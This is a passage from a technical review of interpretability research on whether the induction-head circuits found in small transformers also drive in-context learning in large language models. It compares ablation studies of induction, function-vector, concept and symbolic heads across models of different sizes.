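Researchers can also compare sizes by using a small model's circuit to predict which components matter in a larger one. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) scored each component of a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model by its importance to a task. They then trained a mapping from these scores to the components of the 3-billion-parameter version.

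To test a prediction, they kept the components it ranked highest, replaced the activity of the others with activity from a corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the larger model's behaviour survived. They combined the results for circuits of different sizes into one score, on which a random mapping gets 0.25. The six tasks included indirect object identification, arithmetic and science questions. The mapping averaged 0.44 when tested on each task after training on the other five, compared with 0.38 from analysing the larger model directly.

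A mapping that works on a task it was not trained on must have captured some general correspondence between the models. But because it learned that correspondence from the larger model's behaviour, it may also have learned which of that model's components are useful for almost any task. A control experiment suggests that this happened to some extent. With the small model's scores scrambled, the mapping still achieved 0.40 on one set of science questions, compared with 0.47 with the real scores. On subtraction, scrambling reduced the result from 0.49 to 0.25, so the small model's circuit did contribute there.

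The predictions became less accurate as the gap in size increased, and were much weaker for Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues also did not test plain induction. Their result supports the general idea that circuits in small models are informative about larger ones in the same family, especially when the sizes are close. The thousandfold size range of Anthropic's series is much larger than any gap the mapping was tested on.

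In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied how a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. Using methods developed on small models, they identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the answer letter. Explaining what those heads compute was harder. The team proposed that the heads pick out an item by its place in the list of options. This explanation worked for the usual labels A to D, but only partly when the team replaced them with random letters.

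The Chinchilla study did not examine the induction circuit, so it doesn't test whether that circuit is built the same way in small and large models. It does show that the important heads in a very large model can be found, and that a plausible description of those heads can fail on slightly different inputs. A similar check for induction heads would be to change the repeated text, its length or its position, and test whether the match still depends on previous-token heads.

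### At what level should the circuits match?

Whether two circuits count as the same depends on how detailed the comparison is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all five conditions, the 1.4-billion-parameter model completed about 12% of the sequences correctly. When they kept the same components but allowed them all their outgoing connections, accuracy rose to about 97%. The common core therefore includes nearly all of the circuit's components but lacks most of its individual connections.

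The implementation claim requires more than the same behaviour. In each model, a previous-token head must record the preceding token, and the induction head must match against that record. The number of heads, their layers and their individual connections need not be the same, since these can differ even between models of the same size. On this reading, the evidence supports the claim for Pythia models up to 1.4 billion parameters and, less firmly, for OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models show the behaviour, but Venkatesh did not test whether their induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

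A pointer-arithmetic circuit would fail this test, even though it behaves the same way and also uses two heads in sequence. Counting it as the same mechanism would make the claim of a shared mechanism easier to support but less useful, because disabling a model's previous-token heads would stop copying that depends on them but might not stop copying by pointer arithmetic.

A more detailed comparison would examine the information inside each head. Bayat Makou and colleagues analysed connections between whole components and leave open whether a head uses different internal features for different inputs. They cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that one name-mover head can carry entirely different signals for differently worded prompts while still moving the right name. An induction head in a large model could likewise keep its role on random tokens but, in ordinary text, match on something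 other than the exact preceding token.

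## Do induction heads do as much of the work in larger models?

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, so they could not directly test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models. Other groups have since ablated attention heads in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of them measured few-shot accuracy instead of the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and the two measures give different results.

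### Ablations that seemed to confirm the claim

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They wanted to know how many of these heads the model needs for 14 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning. Removing every head in turn would have taken too many runs, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

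importance of head h = average of |Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ|

Here Aₕ is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The gradient ∂L/∂Aₕ is how fast the loss changes with the output. Multiplying this gradient by the output approximates how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero.

The team then removed heads from least to most important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to remain. After 20% of heads had been removed, the rest still had most of the model's total prefix-matching score, and the total fell steeply only after 40% had been removed.

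Bansal and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that induction heads contribute to sophisticated in-context learning, though they add that other heads do too. But they compared two rankings and did not ablate the induction heads as a group. A head with a high prefix-matching score might be important for some other reason. The high-scoring heads were also in layers from about 31 of 64 upwards, whereas most induction heads in Anthropic's largest models are in the first half of the network.

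Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model, they mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

Some of their tasks used artificial patterns, so that the models had to learn from the examples. In the repetition task, "X H X H" is labelled "Foo" because a pair of letters repeats, while a random sequence such as "Z E W F" is labelled "Bar". In the recursion task, "Foo" marks sequences such as "V D D D". A third task is to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would score 50% on all three. The table shows accuracy with ten examples.

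| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Recursion, Llama-3-8B | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Recursion, InternLM2-20B | 88.5% | 70.3% | 87.1% | 67.5% | 85.1% |
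| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its accuracy on the repetition task by 31.6 percentage points, and removing about 30 lowered it to close to chance. Most of the drops were smaller in InternLM2-20B, but the two models come from different developers, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

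In a further test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same kind. For the letter patterns, these were labels, line breaks and colons. In InternLM2-20B, this lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy on the repetition task fell to 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with removal. A head that cannot attend to its usual target has to attend elsewhere, so it may pass on misleading information. In Llama-3-8B, blocking usually lowered accuracy somewhat less than removal did, but far more than removing random heads. The heads therefore seem to contribute mainly through the induction pattern.

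The team also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to decide whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores eliminated 63.8% of this improvement, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads did not clearly reduce the improvement more than removing random heads.

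*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar dependence in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top induction head had little effect, but removing more than three effectively disabled the model's ability to detect patterns.

These results show that induction heads matter for some few-shot tasks in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. But the results come from classification tasks, where the correct label normally appears among the examples and a head can copy it. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. In particular, they did not check whether the heads they removed were also FV heads.

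### How researchers find FV heads

Todd, Li and colleagues introduced a method for finding FV heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). Yin and Steinhardt applied it to 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

The method tests whether a head's output can get a model to do a task, such as naming a country's capital, when the examples no longer show what the task is.

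1. Run the model on many correct prompts and average the head's output. Call this average āₜ, where t is the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Paris.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, then run it again with the head's output replaced by āₜ.
4. Measure how much the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer to the new case.

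In symbols, the function vector score of head a on a shuffled prompt p̃ is

FV score = f(p̃ | a := āₜ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where f(·)[y] is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y. If the replacement raises the probability of "Lima" from 5% to 15%, the score on that prompt is 0.10. The head's overall score is the average over prompts and tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether these heads together encode the task. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads by FV score and inserted the result a third of the way through the layers while the model processed shuffled prompts. In most models, though not Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy the model had with correct examples.

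The FV score measures how intervening on a head affects few-shot answers, whereas the prefix-matching score only records where a head attends on random text. Comparing the two types of head on few-shot tasks therefore favours FV heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring the heads for the ablations on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. But the test is still closer to how FV heads are selected than to how induction heads are.

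### Removing one type while sparing the other

Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical FV head was around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and a typical induction head was similarly high for FV score.

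This correlation can distort the results of an ablation. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so ablating the top 10% by induction score removes about 102, including any FV head at the 92nd percentile for induction. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be the loss of that FV head rather than of induction.

Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of heads by each score without correcting for this. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of the two targeted ablations became more alike, possibly just because the same heads were in both groups.

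They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared the top 2% of FV heads, and when removing FV heads, they spared the top 2% of induction heads. Removing FV heads still caused a large fall in few-shot accuracy, but in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random ones. The two types mattered about equally in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, and the gap between them widened with model size.

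The way FV heads are selected might explain why removing them lowers few-shot accuracy so much, but it doesn't explain why removing the remaining induction heads has so little effect. The majority claim therefore fails for few-shot accuracy on these 19 tasks in the models above 1 billion parameters.

#### Why the earlier ablations came out differently

Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. That may explain why their results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference, but Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

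Yin and Steinhardt's other explanation is that earlier researchers removed FV heads along with induction heads. This could account for part of Crosbie and Shutova's results, but it fits their 1% ablation less well, because FV heads typically score at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, outside the top 1%. Removing one or two heads that score high on both measures might still have made a large difference.

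The tasks probably matter too. Yin and Steinhardt's include translating words, naming capitals and capitalising letters, though in a few the model selects an item from a list. In the letter-pattern tasks, the answer is an arbitrary label that the model must retrieve from the examples, which suits an induction head much better. Repeating those ablations while leaving the FV heads intact would help separate the two explanations.

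The amount of training may matter too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that removing heads that copy tokens damaged translation, synonym and antonym tasks in Pythia 6.9B, but not in Llama and OLMo models of similar size. The paper suggests that Pythia's two types of copying may be less separate because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. A difference between a large and a small model could therefore reflect how much they trained as well as their size.

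### A 70-billion-parameter model

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) also provide evidence from a much larger model. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, they studied how seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters classify texts after a few examples, usually eight. Their results are for Llama2-70B unless they state otherwise.

They distinguish two requirements for a correct answer. The model's internal states must differ between inputs with different labels, and those differences must point towards the label words in the output. Their ablations link induction heads mainly to the second requirement and previous-token heads to the first.

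A model without induction heads might therefore still encode the distinction between positive and negative reviews but be unable to express it as "positive" or "negative". Yang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the right label is the model's top prediction from its whole vocabulary, so such a model could score badly.

These results suggest that induction heads still contribute to few-shot classification in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they do not show that induction heads account for most of the model's performance. They are also weak evidence that the contribution comes from induction rather than the FV mechanism. Yang and colleagues argue that the outputs of induction heads work as task vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. That is close to the definition of an FV head, so their induction heads may include heads that Yin and Steinhardt would have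 left intact.

### Similar scores, different importance

Yin and Steinhardt's most important finding for the continuity argument is in their appendix. Across the 12 models, induction scores were relatively similar at every size. The highest score in a model rose slightly with size, while the average of the top 2% fell. But as the models grew, induction heads went from mattering about as much as FV heads for few-shot accuracy to mattering no more than random heads.

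Olsson and colleagues used scores like these as part of their evidence that large models resemble small ones. The third premise of their argument is that a change of mechanism would show up in at least one measurement. Here, the relative importance of two mechanisms changed without a matching change in the induction score. The FV scores showed no clear trend with size, so they would not have revealed the change either. Llama 2 had very low FV scores, yet removing its FV heads still did more damage than removing its induction heads.

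Part of the shift with model size could come from FV heads appearing as models get larger. Pythia 70M had very low FV scores, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for FV heads to develop. The seven Pythia models were trained on the same data, which makes size a more plausible cause of the shift than it would be across unrelated models, but the comparison included only one model of each size.

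Kapl and colleagues found another mismatch between score and importance, this time between models with different architectures. At 3 billion parameters, their looped model, which reuses some of its layers, finished training with prefix-matching scores similar to the standard model's. But when they removed larger shares of the induction heads, sparing the top FV heads, the looped model lost more few-shot performance than the standard model, and its token-loss difference fell further.

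The team "grew" its third model from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training. Each copied layer then trained independently. Of the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end, ten descended from two heads in the four-layer model. This is an unusually direct case of a small model's induction heads continuing in a larger one. Even so, removing FV heads reduced the grown model's few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

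The grown model also relied more on induction heads than the standard model, although both ended with the same depth and trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so the difference might be due to chance. If it is real, the course of training can change how much a model uses its induction heads, even between models of the same final size.

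#### Does a higher score go with more in-context learning?

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared the highest induction score in each of eight small models with the model's improvement on a synthetic copying task. The rank correlation was 0.57 (p = 0.139), below the roughly 0.74 needed for significance at the 5% level with only eight models. The induction scores also varied little, from 0.869 to 0.978. The result neither establishes nor rules out a useful relationship.

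The ablation results varied much more than the scores. Removing the single best induction head clearly impaired copying in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes only that induction circuits contribute to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

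### When other heads compensate

Removing a few heads can have little effect even when their mechanism is important, since other heads may take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example using repeated blocks of random tokens, a task that calls for induction. The experiment measured how much lower the loss was on the repeated block than on the original. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. The effect was smallest in two of the larger models, GPT-2 Medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 Large (3.6%).

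GPT-2 Large may still rely substantially on induction for repeated text, because five heads are less than 1% of its 720 and many others can probably do the same job. Removing a connected group of 184 heads, in which induction heads were concentrated, eliminated the whole gain, while removing comparable random groups eliminated only 20–24% of it. But removing the connected group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so much of the damage was not specific to copying.

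Compensation matters for the majority claim because the claim is about induction heads as a group. If a large model spreads induction over more heads, each head can contribute less while the group contributes as much as before. This explanation is harder to apply to Yin and Steinhardt's results because they removed up to 20% of heads. It is still possible, though, because the FV heads they spared often had fairly high induction scores and may have continued some of the copying.

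### The claim on its original measure

Olsson and colleagues' majority claim was about the token-loss difference, so a failure on few-shot accuracy does not refute it. Yin and Steinhardt provide support for this defence. They repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the token-loss difference over 10,000 texts. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did. Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in all three of their 3-billion-parameter models. Removing FV heads harmed few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more.

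The defence has limits. The gap between induction heads and FV heads narrowed as models grew, so their relative importance was not constant on this measure either. Even if an individual induction head matters more than an FV head, induction heads together may not account for most of the total, because other heads and the MLP layers also contribute.

In models below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. The premise of the continuity argument is that induction heads produce most of this difference in small models, so the effect should be clearest there. Olsson and colleagues got their strongest results from attention-only models, whereas Pythia and GPT-2 have MLP layers. That might explain the discrepancy, but it also makes the attention-only results a less secure basis for claims about ordinary models.

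#### What the subtraction hides

Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of heads, or about 51 of the 576 in the standard model, and measured how much each ablation raised the loss at every position in a text. The increase in loss from removing FV heads levelled off after the early part of the text, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing.

The token-loss difference registers only the growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two ablations raise the loss as follows:

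| Heads removed | Increase at the 50th token | Increase at the 500th token | Fall in the token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.40 nats | 0.40 nats | 0 nats |
| Induction heads | 0.10 nats | 0.25 nats | 0.15 nats |

On the token-loss difference, only the induction heads appear to matter. Yet at the 500th token, losing the FV heads costs more.

The standard 3-billion-parameter model broadly fit this pattern. Removing its FV heads harmed its predictions of later tokens more than removing its induction heads did, even though the token-loss difference depended more on the induction heads. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting later tokens.

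This does not show that FV heads do most of the in-context learning in ordinary text. Some of their contribution may come from using the first few tokens, which the token-loss difference leaves out, and some may have nothing to do with context. But it does limit the defence to the claim that induction heads contribute more to the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens. Other heads could still contribute more to the predictions themselves.

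### How FV heads develop during training

The training histories of individual heads may explain why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. At roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, this is about 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Eight snapshots give only approximate dates, but the gap is large. FV heads also emerged later than induction heads in Kapl and colleagues' models.

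The earlier date is close to the phase change that Olsson and colleagues described, while the later one falls well after it, in the long period when their token-loss difference hardly changed. The heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy in the larger models therefore seem to develop mainly when the token-loss difference would show little sign of them. As Kapl and colleagues' models trained, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference declined, because the models' predictions improved more early in a text than late in it.

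Induction heads may still help start few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the main rise in FV scores, and then continued to rise gradually.

Many heads shifted from induction towards FV behaviour during training. Heads that ended up with high FV scores often had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that had a high FV score and later ended up as an induction head. They offer two conjectures about why.

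One explanation is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this account, induction is easier to learn and gives the model a starting point, and some heads then switch to a mechanism that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the order of events, the one-way change, and the finding that the remaining induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models. But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every FV head.

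Yin and Steinhardt's other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because it divides its attention among several functions, even if it can still perform induction. They consider this harder to reconcile with their ablations, in which removing FV heads outside the top 2% for induction still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. That objection is not decisive, because a head at the 93rd percentile for induction counts as a non-induction head under their rule but may well still do some induction.

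Yin and Steinhardt propose testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether FV heads still develop. The HAPAX experiment described earlier came close to this, but FV heads could have developed from the induction heads that remained.

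## Are the more abstract heads of large models the same mechanism?

The behavioural definition of an induction head covers only repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models, the circuit that copies tokens in a two-layer model can also continue patterns between items that are merely similar, if it works on more abstract information. If they are right, some heads that later researchers named differently might also be induction heads in this wider sense, and the shared mechanism could account for more in-context learning than the ablations suggest.

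### From identical tokens to similar ones

In symbols, the literal rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The general rule is

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

where A* is similar to A, and B* to B, in the model's internal representation. Literal copying is the special case in which the similar items are identical.

Suppose a text contains the German sentence "Der Hund schläft" and then the start of its translation, "The dog". The current word, A, is "dog". The head matches it to a similar earlier word, "Hund", which is A*. The next German word, "schläft", is B*, so the head attends to it and helps the model predict the English equivalent, "sleeps". That word appears nowhere in the text, so the model could not produce it by literal copying.

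The looser form of the hypothesis is that circuits that work like the one in two-layer models do most of the in-context learning in large models. The stricter form is that the same heads that copy random tokens also perform the more abstract tasks. Evidence against the stricter form need not refute the looser one, because different heads could follow the same rule.

Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways one head could both copy repeated text and match more abstract patterns. It might run a general algorithm that reduces to copying when the text repeats, much as translation reduces to copying when both languages are English. Or it might copy when it reads token information directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where "dog" and "Hund" may have similar vectors. The researchers could not check either idea in their large models.

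### Three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model

As examples, Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from this 40-layer model.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in their text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

All three count as induction heads under the behavioural definition. The first repeats names and sentences from *Harry Potter*.

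Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head text in English, French and German. It attends to the earlier sentence roughly word by word, jumping around where the word order differs. The simple rule doesn't explain these jumps. If the French is "Le chat noir" and the English has reached "The", the rule points to "chat", the word after "Le", but the next English word is "black". A head that attends to "noir" must be using more than the order of the French words. The translation head also doesn't always raise the right word's probability directly. The team guesses that later layers process its output further, so the head would do only part of the translation.

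The test for the pattern-matching head used lines of words that each followed one of four templates, chosen at random, and ended with a number identifying the template. To predict the number, the head has to find an earlier line with the same template. At the end of "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different one. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions, compared with about a quarter if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

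Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as "plausibility" because it covers only a few tasks. The examples show that one head can both repeat random tokens and do something more abstract. But the researchers picked three heads out of 1,600 as illustrations and did not ablate them, so the examples do not show how common such heads are or how much the model depends on them.

### Matching on more context

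The smallest step beyond the literal rule is to match several preceding tokens instead of one. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained transformers on strings from artificial languages. Each input used a new language with randomly generated rules, which the model had to infer from the strings. The team found evidence that successful transformers relied on "n-gram heads", which match a sequence of tokens. Building such heads into 340-million-parameter models also improved their predictions of ordinary text by up to about 0.07 nats per token.

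These heads do not clearly distinguish large models from small ones. In the Redwood Research replication described earlier, assuming that an induction head could match on the last two tokens explained more of its effect, even in a two-layer model.

A head may also need to learn which of several earlier continuations is relevant. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from shuffled chunks of random tokens. If two of the chunks are "b c a" and "c b a", then "c" is followed by "a" in the first and by "b" in the second, so a head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" cannot predict which comes next.

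The team selected induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In every model, some of these heads learned to attend to the continuation from the right kind of chunk. These "adaptive" heads were in later layers than the "static" ones, which did not learn this. Four other models gave similar results. The difference also appeared in ordinary language. In a text that mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco and then returned to the Alamo, an adaptive head at the next "San" attended more to "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

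Ablating all the induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in the two smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance, so other heads in that model may be able to perform part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, the ablation removed static and adaptive heads together, so it does not show how much the models depended on the adaptive ones.

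Another ablation suggests how the adaptive heads get the context they need. When Saanum and colleagues removed a previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right context. The previous-token head therefore seems to pass on more than the identity of one token. It can probably do this because the vector it reads already contains information from earlier tokens.

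This result favours a shared mechanism, since a more capable induction head appears to rely on the same kind of earlier head as a simple one. But adaptive heads still copy a token from the text, and translation can't be done that way.

### Heads that copy whole words

Translation also poses a problem because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues give an example in which the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English takes two. They looked for heads that copy a word as a unit, which they call concept induction heads. They call ordinary induction heads token induction heads.

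Their method uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains some random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens again and the first token of the word. In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the first half, which leaves nothing useful to copy. The team takes a head's output from the clean prompt, at the position just before the word's second occurrence, and inserts it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. They then calculate

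concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the inserted output) − P(c₂ without it)]

where c₂ is the word's second token, here "ax". A head that passed on only the next token would help with "w". One that also raises the probability of "ax" is probably carrying information about the whole word. The token copying score works the same way, but uses random tokens and measures the probability of the next one.

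Feucht and colleagues applied both scores to four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Few heads scored high on both. The scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia 6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. Token heads and concept heads also tend to attend to different positions. When Llama-2-7B was about to repeat "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", where the model had processed the whole word.

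The team then ablated each type while the model completed lists of ten items. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect copying nonsense. Removing token heads had the reverse effect. The model could still copy a list of English words after either ablation, presumably because either type of head is enough. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short piece of Python code in an equivalent form.

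Token heads and concept heads were less clearly separated in other models. Removing concept heads also impaired nonsense copying in OLMo-2-7B, and Pythia 6.9B needed its token heads for translation too. Even in Llama-2-7B, the head with the third-highest token copying score also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. The difference between the two types was smaller for single-token words, as expected if the distinction depends on the size of the unit.

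Concept heads also differ from FV heads, at least in translation. When the team moved the output of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B tended to produce the first prompt's word in the second prompt's output language. If the first prompt asked for "child", the model gave the Chinese for "child". Moving FV heads' output from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the second prompt's word.

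So concept heads seem to convey which word to produce, and FV heads which language to produce it in. But the division is not complete. The FV result did not hold for every set of languages, and in both Llama models the same head had the highest concept copying score and the highest FV score.

### Heads that follow a pattern of roles

A still more abstract task uses groups of words that have no similarity in meaning. After "cat lamp cat", "road blue road" and "milk stone", the next word should be "milk", because each group has the form ABA. Nothing earlier in the text shows what comes after "stone", and the three groups share no words.

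In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B solves such problems. With two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of arbitrary tokens, the model answered 95% of them correctly. The team proposes that it does so in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in each group and record their roles, such as "same as the first item".
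2. Symbolic induction heads use the earlier groups to predict the role of the missing item.
3. Retrieval heads find the token that has that role in the current group.

To find the heads for the first two stages, the team compared prompts in which the same token had different roles. In "cat lamp cat" the last "cat" repeats the first item, while in "lamp cat cat" it repeats the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt into the other makes the model apply the first prompt's pattern, that output probably represents the token's role rather than the token itself.

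As the proposal predicts, symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the last item in each earlier group. Ablating the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas a control ablation had to remove almost all the heads to do the same. However, the heads' outputs also retain some information about particular tokens, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

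Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but at 0.82 with the FV score. Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same set.

The team calculated the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks that they used to find the symbolic heads, so the two scores would tend to agree. The correlation might be lower for FV scores based on other tasks. The weak linear correlation of 0.13 doesn't rule out that a few heads do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads typically rank fairly high for induction, and the correlation could still be weak if a few very high scores dominate the calculation.

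#### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the word "induction" more loosely in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. Their semantic induction heads attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word. After a text about a pen used for writing, for instance, such a head might attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely. The current word doesn't have to match an earlier one, so these heads don't follow the matching half of the rule.

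In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the team measured how much of a head's boost to earlier tokens went to the related word. This share reached almost 0.3 for the link between a verb and its object, compared with less than 0.1 for an arbitrary token. In a separate training run, some of these heads developed as the model began to solve few-shot tasks, after about 4 billion tokens. That is within the period when Olsson and colleagues saw ordinary induction heads form, so we cannot separate the contributions of the two types by timing alone.

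### One family or several mechanisms?

The table compares the types by the two halves of the general rule and by whether the standard test would find them.

| Type of head | What it matches | What it passes on | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | The preceding token | A token | High by definition |
| Adaptive | The preceding token and its context | A token | High, since the test selected them |
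| Concept | Probably the preceding word | A word's meaning | Usually low |
| Symbolic | A position in a pattern | A role | Largely unrelated |
| Semantic | Nothing in particular | A related word | Unknown |

On one reading, most of these heads form a single family. They find the place in the earlier text that corresponds to the current one and pass on information from it, and they differ only in whether they work with tokens, words or roles. Small and large models would then share the same general procedure, even if large models apply it to more abstract material.

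This reading explains why the translation and pattern-matching heads also repeat random tokens, and why some heads in Llama-2-7B copy both tokens and words. It also fits how heads change during training. Many FV heads begin as induction heads. Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, though this pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

On the other reading, heads are separate mechanisms if removing each one has a different effect, however similar their descriptions sound. This reading better explains the ablations in Llama-2-7B and the low correlation in Llama3-70B. It also fits the HAPAX experiment, in which models learned abstractive tasks with little copying. A common origin is compatible with this reading, since a head can start with one function and end with another.

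The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "induction". Yang, Campbell and colleagues explicitly extend the term to any process that predicts the next token from the transitions seen in the text. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) extends it to heads that follow relations between words and then shift their attention to a neighbouring position. Such definitions capture real similarities, but the broader they are, the fewer predictions they support. The narrow definition implies that a head will repeat random tokens, and the standard circuit implies that it will fail without a previous-token head. If "induction" covers any use of earlier text to predict the next token, finding it in a large model is unsurprising, and hardly any result could show that the mechanism had changed.

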